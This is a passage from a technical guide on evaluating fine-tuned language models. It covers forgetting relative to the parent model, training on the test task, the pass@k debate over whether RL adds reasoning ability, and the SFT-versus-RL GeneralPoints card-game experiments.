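People disagree about whether a test of preserved abilities should include instruction following. Suppose the base model satisfies 20% of the limits in a set of requests, the parent 75% and the tuned model 60%. The tuned model scores 15 points below its parent but 40 points above the base model. Someone deciding whether to release the model has good reason to count the 15-point drop, but someone asking whether fine-tuning damaged what pretraining supplied has little reason to, because most of the parent's score came from instruction tuning. Both can accept the same numbers, so the evaluator should report all three scores and label the drop as forgetting of an earlier tuning stage.

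This works only if the base model has had no instruction tuning, which is becoming less true. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training on selected data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, lists instruction data, synthetic mathematics and code in this stage. One stated purpose is to give the model "math-centric skills". The successor's base model, Olmo 3 Base, went through 100 billion tokens of mid-training, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Of these, 5.0% came from the instruction collection Flan and 1.1% from Tulu 3 SFT, a dataset originally made for supervised fine-tuning. Another 10.7% was synthetic mathematics, and at least 7% was synthetic "thinking" data, much of it written-out reasoning from other models.

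The 20% in the example could therefore come from ordinary web text, a billion tokens of instruction examples, or both. If the developer has released a checkpoint from before mid-training, the evaluator can test that too. Otherwise, the evaluator can accurately record the ability in the table only as "present in the released base model", without claiming how it got there.

Ai2 publishes its training data, so anyone can look up these percentages. Most developers don't publish theirs, but outsiders can still detect the practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term *training on the test task* for any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the training data to include test questions. A developer might add multiple-choice questions from other sources,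 rewrite web text as questions and answers, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Larger training budgets generally produce better scores, so they had to allow for compute. They fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, r is the chance level, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the lead of newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

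Next they fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more, and some that had scored no better than chance gained more than ten points. This is probably because the newer models had already been trained for these tasks before their release as base models.

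A further experiment makes it unlikely that the lead came from memorised test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, which scores the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a large lead appeared. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats. Switching MMLU from lettered options to answer likelihoods removed the lead there. So the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

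Even after this much fine-tuning, accuracy still rose with pretraining compute, so the tuning didn't remove all the real differences between models. The researchers also recreated the gap by tuning some of the older models on the task data, then removed it by tuning them all.

An evaluator who can't get the parent model shouldn't use another base model of similar size as the baseline, because the two may have had very different amounts of training on the test task. After equal tuning, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. The gain from fine-tuning also depends on how much of this training the parent has already had, so a team that gains 20 points with an old parent hasn't necessarily found better data than a team that gains 2 points with a new one.

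The study also complicates the requirement that the parent score above chance. The Pythia models, trained on a text collection that probably contained little test-like material, scored at chance at every size. After tuning, their scores improved with compute in the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Tuning may have elicited an ability the models already had, but three passes through 100,000 examples is a lot of training, and they may have learned some of that ability during tuning.

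### Tuning a model at different points in pretraining

Sun and Dredze looked more closely at a single model, OLMo-1B, which has one billion parameters and whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout pretraining. They chose checkpoints at even intervals and fine-tuned each one in two ways. For task-specific tuning, they trained a separate copy of the checkpoint on each of four datasets, including XSum (summaries) and MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), using 6,000 examples from each. For instruction tuning, they trained every checkpoint on a general mixture of data. They then compared each checkpoint before and after tuning, using 18 datasets in all.

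Without fine-tuning, the model improved on some tests, such as HellaSwag, early in pretraining and then levelled off. It never improved on others, including MNLI, XSum and the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Fine-tuning barely helped on the first group but greatly improved scores on the second at every checkpoint.

A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this, because tuning didn't help even at early checkpoints, when the model was still poor at HellaSwag. However, the comparison isn't entirely even, since the researchers tested HellaSwag only after general instruction tuning, while MNLI had 6,000 tuning examples of its own. That probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because BoolQ had no tuning set of its own either, and performance on it still improved. With only one small model and so few tasks, the result is best read as a strong tendency.

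On MNLI, the untuned model's accuracy stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after the same tuning. Pretraining must have taught the model something relevant that testing it without tuning didn't detect. A chance-level score therefore shows only that the base model doesn't display the ability under that prompt.

The parent's score also limits what a test can show about fine-tuning. When the parent is already strong, the test has more room to show damage than benefit, but it can show only benefit when the parent scores at chance. If a team reports that fine-tuning "improved general ability" because of gains on tests where the parent scored at chance, those gains are no evidence that the model kept its other skills.

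### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Whether fine-tuning adds abilities or only elicits them is most disputed for RL with verifiable rewards. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice, the evaluator samples n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

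1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With one correct answer in ten, for example, pass@5 is 50%.

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%. After RL, it solves the easier one on 60% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

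Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeatedly found this pattern when they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics. The RL versions were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

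With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so they read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in code, where luck is a poor explanation because a program has to pass every unit test. The coding runs started from models that had already had other tuning, so they compare each RL model with the model it was trained from and are not direct evidence about pretraining. The evidence that the base model could already produce the RL model's solutions is weaker. Part of it rests on the probabilities the base model assigned to 16 solutions to each of two problems.

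By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by *distillation*, which is SFT on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. This fits the explanation that RL can only reinforce what the model already writes, while distillation adds solutions from the stronger model.

The replies dispute both the findings and how they were measured. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer RL training does expand what a model can solve, and reports strategies that the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to counting right answers alone and proposes CoT-Pass@K, which also considers whether the reasoning is correct. It argues that RL promotes correct reasoning and that ordinary pass@k can miss this effect.

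Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but argue that the model can still gain new abilities. RL commonly samples eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model writes. Average pass@256 across problems can therefore fall while the model learns to solve new ones.

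To check this, they followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in RL training, while more problems that had been solvable became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

That is good evidence against using the average alone, but weaker evidence that RL created an ability from nothing. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so "never solved" can mean "rarely solved". Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise separately. Also, when all eight answers to a problem are wrong, training can only make those answers less likely. There is no correct solution to reward, so at least some of the improvement probably comes from solutions that the model already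 gave a little probability.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids much of this uncertainty by using small models with known training data. The researchers pretrained a model on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RL at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution only if every step was right. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Both camps can therefore be right about their own experiments. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble pretraining data, and on them RL mostly elicits abilities the model already has. RL adds more when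 the training problems are just beyond the range the model can solve reliably.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the distinction between adding an ability and eliciting one look less sharp. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds on about 0.004% of attempts, and even its pass@256 is under 1%. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem on 36% of attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define the term.

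The dispute was still going in October 2026, when *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argued that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss at larger k. An evaluator has to say what "has the ability" means, but doesn't have to settle the dispute. For an unrelated-task test, pass@1 is usually the sensible choice, because most users see one answer. Testing a claim that RL taught a model something new requires a large k, and the base model must get the same number of attempts. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so the number of attempts has to stay realistic.

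The evaluator should also list which problems only the trained model solved and which only the base model solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the second group, since a better final score can hide these losses. Results also depend on which checkpoint is tested. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, Chen and colleagues' model gained 0.4 points in pass@1 on two harder benchmarks and lost 4.6 points in pass@256.

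### If pretraining covered everything

A sceptic might say that pretraining data now includes something from almost every task, so no task is really out-of-distribution and the classification is meaningless.

A test far from the fine-tuning data may indeed be familiar from pretraining. If a model's training data is open, researchers can at least check. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's output against its entire training data, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is 4.6 trillion tokens. Only 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.03%, come from the tuning stages after mid-training. Like other text-overlap checks, the tool can miss reworded sources.

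The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with the parent model. The law questions are useful because pretraining covered law. If it hadn't, the parent would have been guessing, and fine-tuning would have had no knowledge of law to damage.

Covering a task in pretraining also doesn't guarantee that the model can do it. Sun and Dredze considered MNLI and XSum the datasets most likely to have leaked into OLMo's pretraining data, yet the model never improved on either before tuning. In the synthetic experiments, RL could carry skills over to a new context only once that context made up a large enough share of the pretraining data, somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. A sceptic who says that pretraining "covered" a task should therefore report how much of it the data contained and at what difficulty, and should still test whether the parent model can do it.

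## Testing changed versions of the trained task

A changed-task test keeps the trained task but alters its rule, wording, domain or difficulty. Evaluators use it to find out whether a model learned a skill or only a routine. The results can be hard to interpret. In 2025, three research groups used the card game GeneralPoints, saw broadly the same failure, and each explained it differently.

### One hand under two rules

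*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) introduced the game. The model gets four cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The prompt states the rule each time, so the model has the information it needs.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give the hand ace, 3, king, 6 as an example. Under the training rule, one solution is

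(10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24.

Under the test rule that equation comes to 33, because the king is now worth 13. A solution that works is

(6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24.

The model has to list the cards, then their numbers, and then the equation. The evaluator can therefore see whether a wrong answer comes from giving the king the wrong value or from bad arithmetic.

Every OOD hand contains at least one face card. Without that requirement, about a third of random hands would contain none, and the new rule would not affect them. But the requirement also puts an 11, 12 or 13 in every test hand, and the training hands never use numbers above 10. The test therefore changes both the rule and the range of numbers, so a low score could be due to either change.

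### The original result

Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images. They first used SFT to train it to answer in the right format. The resulting checkpoint is the parent model for two separate runs, one with more SFT and one with RL, which used equal computation. At test time, the model had up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback after each failure, and a hand counted as solved if any attempt gave a correct equation.

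They ran the same comparison on a navigation task, in which the model follows directions through a city. In training it turns by compass direction ("northwest"), and in the OOD test it has to use relative directions ("slightly left"). For both tasks they also changed what the model sees while keeping the rule. In the card task they trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and in the navigation task they trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in cities around the world.

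| OOD test | Parent | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new rule | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as pictures, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

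The navigation figures for new rules are the share of individual steps the model got right. RL improved every OOD score and SFT lowered every one. Chu and colleagues summed this up as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

The size of the effect varies a lot. On the text version of the card game, RL gained only 3.5 points, and that gain depended on the model having several attempts. Chu and colleagues found that RL gained 0.48 points with one attempt per hand and 5.99 with ten. The picture version is a poor example of memorisation because SFT didn't match RL there even on the trained rule, and ten further runs with other settings didn't change that.

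The navigation result could come from models continuing to use the compass words they were trained on, rather than from a collapse of spatial skill. In one failure that Chu and colleagues show, the instruction is to turn right to face northwest, and an overfitted model answers "northwest", which was correct under the training rule. The routes they show also begin with a turn, and two wrong attempts end the episode. A model that keeps using compass words would therefore usually fail before it reached the "forward" steps, which are the same under both rules.

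The test prompt for the card game may also be flawed. The printed example gives the new face-card values at the top, but its description of the answer format still lists face cards as 10. If the real prompts contained that line, a model that used 10 was following one of two contradictory instructions. This wouldn't explain why RL did better than SFT, since both models received the same prompts, but it could have lowered all the card scores.

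"Memorizes" is also a strong word for what happened. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples. A model that counts a king as 10 in a hand it has never seen, and finds an equation that makes 24 with that value, has no example to copy. It has generalised to new hands without applying the rule in the prompt.

To check whether their SFT data was at fault, they also trained on longer exchanges that included wrong attempts and feedback, and OOD accuracy still fell. They concluded that SFT causes memorisation whatever the data. That is a lot to conclude from one variation, especially as the new data still used a single rule for the face cards.

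### An early peak

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B, but tested many checkpoints during training. OOD accuracy on the card game peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen, and then declined. Meanwhile, loss on held-out hands under the training rule kept falling and accuracy on them kept rising, so a team that tracked only in-distribution results would have missed the OOD decline.

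The early rise in OOD accuracy has several causes. At checkpoint 10 the model solved no OOD hands, and 80% of its attempts had an illegal format. By checkpoint 30 only 1% of attempts had an illegal format, and OOD accuracy was 10.3%. Over the next few dozen checkpoints the model also used numbers that weren't in the hand less often. Jin and colleagues attribute the later part of the rise, from checkpoint 50 to 140, mainly to better arithmetic.

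OOD loss would not have helped find the peak. It was lowest at checkpoint 30 and then rose, even as the model solved more OOD hands. Jin and colleagues explain that the model increasingly gave face cards their old value, which raises the loss. But when it got the values right, it was more likely to find a correct equation.

The exact position of the peak doesn't mean much. The test had 234 hands, so the reported 17.5% at checkpoint 140 means 41 solved hands. Checkpoint 100 solved 40, and checkpoint 150 solved 35. These figures fit a broad plateau better than a sharp peak. The later decline is a separate and more important finding.

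Next, Jin and colleagues started RL from different SFT checkpoints. For Llama, RL recovered some of the lost OOD accuracy if it began between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but not if it began earlier or later. They argue that RL learns from the contrast between better and worse answers, which is small when nearly all the answers fail or nearly all succeed. In the range where RL worked, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule.

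This fits what Chu and colleagues saw at the extremes. When they applied RL to the original Llama model without any SFT, it wrote long, unusable answers (in one case a Python program) and never improved. RL also failed to restore a navigation model's OOD accuracy after it had fallen below 1%. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points for RL, and that the highest-scoring SFT model isn't necessarily the best one.

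RL generally didn't raise OOD accuracy above its peak early in SFT, so Jin and colleagues argue that RL restores an ability that SFT had damaged rather than creating a new one. But their comparison favours SFT. They chose the best SFT checkpoint by its OOD scores, so some of its lead may be luck, and they compared it with the end of the RL run.

Nobody could have found checkpoint 140 by testing hands under the training rule. To use the early peak in practice, a team needs some hands with the new rule, and once it has chosen a checkpoint with them, they are no longer an independent test. It would have to report results on a different set, and preferably on a different change of rule. (Mosbach and colleagues had the same difficulty when they chose checkpoints by HANS scores; the general rules for choosing a checkpoint come later.)

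Chu and Jin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both groups found that, from a well-trained SFT checkpoint, more SFT lowers OOD accuracy and RL raises it. They disagree about whether RL adds new ability or recovers ability the model had lost. The answer matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether RL is necessary at all, but it hardly matters to someone who has only a late SFT checkpoint, because RL can improve that checkpoint either way.

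Jin and colleagues also suggest that SFT and RL behave differently because many hands have several solutions. If the training data gives (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) for the sample hand, SFT raises the probability of that equation and lowers that of (10 × 3) − (6 × 1), which is equally correct. RL rewards both. Over many hands, SFT may therefore teach the model to reject valid ways of reaching 24. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a model would ignore the new value of a king.

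### Scoring by the old rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated that question by tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples from Chu and colleagues' data, which included answers but no reasoning. They then tested more changes than before. In two tests, all the face cards count as 5 or as 7, which changes the rule but adds no new numbers. A third test includes at least one card with a value from 14 to 19, and a fourth uses five cards. They treat the original test, in which the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, as a mixed case because it combines a new rule with new numbers.

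Their *validity* measure separates following the rule from solving the problem. An answer is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal equation, whether or not the result is 24. Validity was high at the start of SFT and then fell rapidly, except for Qwen on the card game, where it stayed moderate. So the models could follow the new rule at first but largely stopped doing so during training.

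They then built a *fake environment*, in which the prompt gives a new rule but the scorer still uses the old one. Suppose the prompt sets kings to 5 and the model answers (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) for the sample hand. This answer fails the ordinary test but passes in the fake environment. A high score in the fake environment therefore indicates that the model does the arithmetic correctly but follows the old rule instead of the one in the prompt.

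The table gives success rates for five kinds of training. "Varied rules" means the training prompts give the face cards different values from one example to the next. "Reasoning" means the training answers include worked-out steps.

| Model and training | Trained rule | All 5 | 11, 12, 13 | Values 14–19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 68% |
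| Llama, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama, varied rules and reasoning | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% | 0% |
| Llama, RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen, answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 26% | 0% |
| Qwen, varied rules and reasoning | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 29% | 0% |
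| Qwen, RL | 93% | 80% | 80% | 69% | 22% | 5% |

The first row is the best evidence for Lin and colleagues' explanation. Llama solved no hands with face cards worth 5, yet it scored 68% in the fake environment, almost as high as its 71% under the trained rule. It could still solve the hands but was using the wrong card values. Qwen, however, scored only 1% in the fake environment, so habit can't account for most of its failures.

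Lin and colleagues emphasize training on varied rules, which raised Llama's score from 0% to 64% when face cards were worth 5. But on the original OOD test, where face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, varied rules brought Llama to only 6% and Qwen to 7%. Training on worked-out reasoning brought both models to 86% on that test, even though face cards were always worth 10 in training. So in GeneralPoints, the fixed prompt explains why models failed on a new rule with familiar numbers, while the original OOD test was hard mainly because models that answered without reasoning couldn't handle larger numbers.

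In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the fixed prompt was, by contrast, the main problem. Lin and colleagues trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" and then changed the names of the moves. With answers only, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with new ones, and its fake score was 93%. Adding reasoning alone raised the share solved with new names to 22% when those names were arbitrary symbols. Replacing the names with random words during training raised it to 84%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

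Training on varied names alone did not help Qwen solve harder puzzles that require planning further ahead. On a larger grid with two boxes, it lowered Qwen's score from 19% to 9%, while training on varied names with reasoning raised the score to 40%.

Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving too far from its parent. A mild penalty cut Llama's fake score on the card game from 68% to 0% and raised its score with face cards worth 5 from 0% to 17%. But it lowered accuracy under the trained rule from 71% to 56%.

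These results contradict the claim that SFT memorises regardless of the training data, but they are weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL. The worked-out reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL, so the successful SFT models were imitating an RL-trained model. Lin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint for each row by its average score on these same tests, excluding the fake one, which probably makes every score somewhat higher than it would be on fresh tests. On Sokoban, the RL-trained Llama model solved only 43% of puzzles even with the names used in training, so beating it is weak evidence for SFT.

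### Better generalisation or a closer test?

Training on varied rules may improve test results by bringing the test closer to the training data, rather than by making the model generalise better. In the varied training set, face cards count as 8 or 9 in some examples, and as 7, 8 and 9 in others. A test in which they count as 7 is then a new combination of a familiar kind, which is hardly a new rule.

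The coverage sheet shows that the same test questions can be further from the original training data than from the varied data. Its task row would read "face cards count as 10" for the original data and "face cards count as the prompt states, with values from 7 to 10" for the varied data. A test with face cards worth 5 contradicts the first description, but it fits the second except that 5 is outside the stated range.

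The improvement still has value. When every training prompt has the same rule, the habits "count a king as 10" and "count a king as whatever the prompt gives" both fit the data perfectly. Adding more hands with the same rule can't distinguish between them, but varying the rule in training can, because counting a king as 10 then produces wrong answers. The model has learned something more general, and the evaluator needs a more distant test to find out how general.

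RL with a fixed rule also rewards both habits equally, yet in Chu and colleagues' experiments the RL model did better with the new rule than the SFT model. So the methods do seem to differ when the data is narrow. This could be because RL changes the model's habits less, since it trains on answers that the model already gives. But SFT's failure on narrow data doesn't imply that it would fail on data in which the rule varies.

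A fair test of the model trained on varied face-card values would change something that stayed fixed in its training too. Chu and colleagues always kept the target at 24, but it can be any whole number, so one could set it to 30, or make aces count as 11. If the model also adapted to a new target, that would be good evidence it had learned to follow the stated rules in general. The 0% to 1% scores with five cards are discouraging but inconclusive, because adding a card also makes the game harder.

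When reporting such a result, the evaluator should say which features varied in training and which feature the test changed. Others can check the claim "SFT with varied face-card values generalises to unseen values" because it includes the training condition the result depended on, which "SFT generalises" leaves out.

### Equal amounts of data

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) points out that giving SFT and RL the same problems doesn't give them the same amount of training material. The paper's RL run sampled eight solutions to each problem, while SFT normally gets one correct solution.

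They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics instead of GeneralPoints, then tested it on other mathematics benchmarks and on twelve general tasks, including science questions and planning. The study tests the broader claim that SFT is inherently worse at generalising, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a king worth 13, because the general tasks go well beyond a changed rule.

RL raised the average on the general tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Hou and colleagues then matched SFT to RL in four ways:

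- With the same problems and one correct solution to each (about 15,000 solutions), SFT did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the general tasks.
- With only the problems that the RL run had solved at least once (about 10,000 solutions), SFT did better on the general tasks than it had with the larger set. Problems that are too hard for the model may do some harm.
- With as many correct solutions as the RL run had produced (about 39,000), SFT came close to RL.
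- With as many solutions in total (about 138,000, of which 98,000 had wrong final answers), SFT matched RL.

Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong solutions helps because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. They also tested whether the extra computation, rather than the extra data, was responsible, and report that the result supports their conclusion about the data.

The source of the solutions mattered too. SFT did best, and beat RL, when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained with RL and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. On a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture effectively tied with RL (42.6 against 42.5), while SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone scored 39.7. These results support the view that the data matters more than the training method, but the successful recipes still relied heavily on solutions from an RL run, as they did in Lin and colleagues'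 experiments.

Hou and colleagues think that larger sets work better because they include more of the uncommon ways to solve a problem. A language model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138 methods. Larger sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used rare methods more often on general questions and succeeded with them more often. This evidence is correlational and depends on the language model's labels.

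They add a proof for a simplified network, in which each question has K correct answers that stand for different methods. RL learns all K about equally and generalises to every test mixture. SFT does as well as RL on methods that make up at least 1/log K of the answers for a question, but it gets at most half of the test right if the test depends on methods rarer than 1/K. The network has one attention layer and learns in a single step, so the proof illustrates the idea more than it confirms it. The result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' point about hands with several solutions. It also partly supports Chu and colleagues, since RL does better in this model when the SFT data is narrow.

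### What a changed-task score is evidence for

The grade-school team can apply these methods to its own changed-rule test, in which "a dozen" means ten. Suppose a farmer sells three dozen eggs at $2 per egg. The new rule gives $60 and the old one $72. If the team records both answers, it can tell a model that ignored the new definition from one that got the multiplication wrong. The team can score the same output against both answers, so it doesn't need to run the model again.

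The team should also test each change separately before combining them. It could test the old rule with familiar numbers, the new rule with familiar numbers, the old rule with larger numbers, and then the new rule with larger numbers. In GeneralPoints, separate tests showed that varied prompts solved one problem but barely affected another, which the single test with 11, 12 and 13 couldn't have shown.

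The same tests need to be run on the parent model. A chat model can probably use an unusual definition of "dozen" before fine-tuning. If the tuned model does worse than the parent, training on word problems has weakened its ability to follow a stated rule in this kind of problem.

Even then, the result applies only to word problems. A model that ignores a new value for "dozen" might still follow a request to answer in fifty words, because thousands of training examples taught it how to handle word problems and none involved length limits. The score is even less informative about abilities further from the task. A model can give kings their new value and solve the hand without using any law, French or history, so a high score doesn't show whether it has kept them. A low score doesn't show that it has lost them either, since Llama's 0% with face cards worth 5 didn't even show that it had lost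 its arithmetic.

In Hou and colleagues' results, three models had nearly identical scores on MATH-500 but very different scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The RL model scored 74.8% on MATH-500 and 45.7% on MMLU-Pro. An SFT model trained on the RL model's solutions scored 74.8% and 19.4%, and another trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 75.0% and 1.1%. A score of 1.1% on a multiple-choice test is far below guessing, so much of that model's shortfall probably comes from the format of its answers and not from lost knowledge.

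## Mathematics as the yardstick for general competence

Hou and colleagues' three models would have seemed equally good if tested only on mathematics. Similarly, developers often tune a model on mathematics, report a higher mathematics score, and describe the model as better at reasoning. They may be right, but they need tests outside mathematics to show it.

### Why mathematics stands in for reasoning

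Mathematics is easy to mark because, as Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, the problems are well posed and the answer is often a single number or expression that a program can check. An essay on contract law takes much more work to mark. RL with verifiable rewards needs the same kind of check, so one collection of problems can supply the training data, the reward and the test. Some people also care about mathematical ability itself because they hope that models will automate scientific discovery.

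Inferring that a model is more capable because it is better at mathematics requires several assumptions. The score has to reflect skill rather than recall, which is doubtful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Other tasks have to use the same skill, but a medical exam mostly requires medical knowledge, and a request for a fifty-word answer mostly requires attention to the request. Training also has to raise the score by improving the shared skill.

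The assumption about training is easy to overlook because mathematics may predict other scores quite well until someone trains a model on it. Larger models with more pretraining tend to be better at most things, so a model that solves more competition problems probably knows more law too. Similarly, pupils with good marks in Latin may also have good marks in physics because diligent pupils do well in both, but coaching them in Latin won't teach them physics.

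### An audit of open models

Huan and colleagues tested over 20 openly released reasoning models on twelve benchmarks, in three groups:

- **Mathematics:** MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, 30 problems each), and OlympiadBench.
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists).
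- **Non-reasoning:** CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and HaluEval (spotting made-up content).

To compare models, they defined a *Transferability Index*. For each benchmark, take the relative gain,

g = (tuned score − parent score) / parent score.

Then average g within each group and divide:

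index = 100 × (mean g on the other group) / (mean g on mathematics).

A positive index means that scores in the other group rose along with mathematics, and a negative one means that they fell.

Huan and colleagues reported this index for 15 tuned models. On other reasoning tests, it was positive for 14 of them. On non-reasoning tests, it was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. Their conclusion that most models fail to transfer their gains in mathematics therefore rests mainly on the non-reasoning tests.

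The audit alone can't show that SFT caused the losses. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned parents, while all six RL models started from base models. Instruction-tuned parents usually score higher to begin with, so their scores can fall further. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 64.6% on HaluEval, while Qwen2.5-7B scores 17.2%. One of the RL models, DAPO-Qwen-32B, also declined, from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval.

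### One parent, the same problems, two methods

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison in which every run started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which produces long exploratory reasoning, and another on solutions from its ordinary mode. The RL reward depended only on the final answer. The RL run lasted 140 steps of 512 problems each, and the SFT runs used the same batch size for about as many steps.

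| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, ordinary | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
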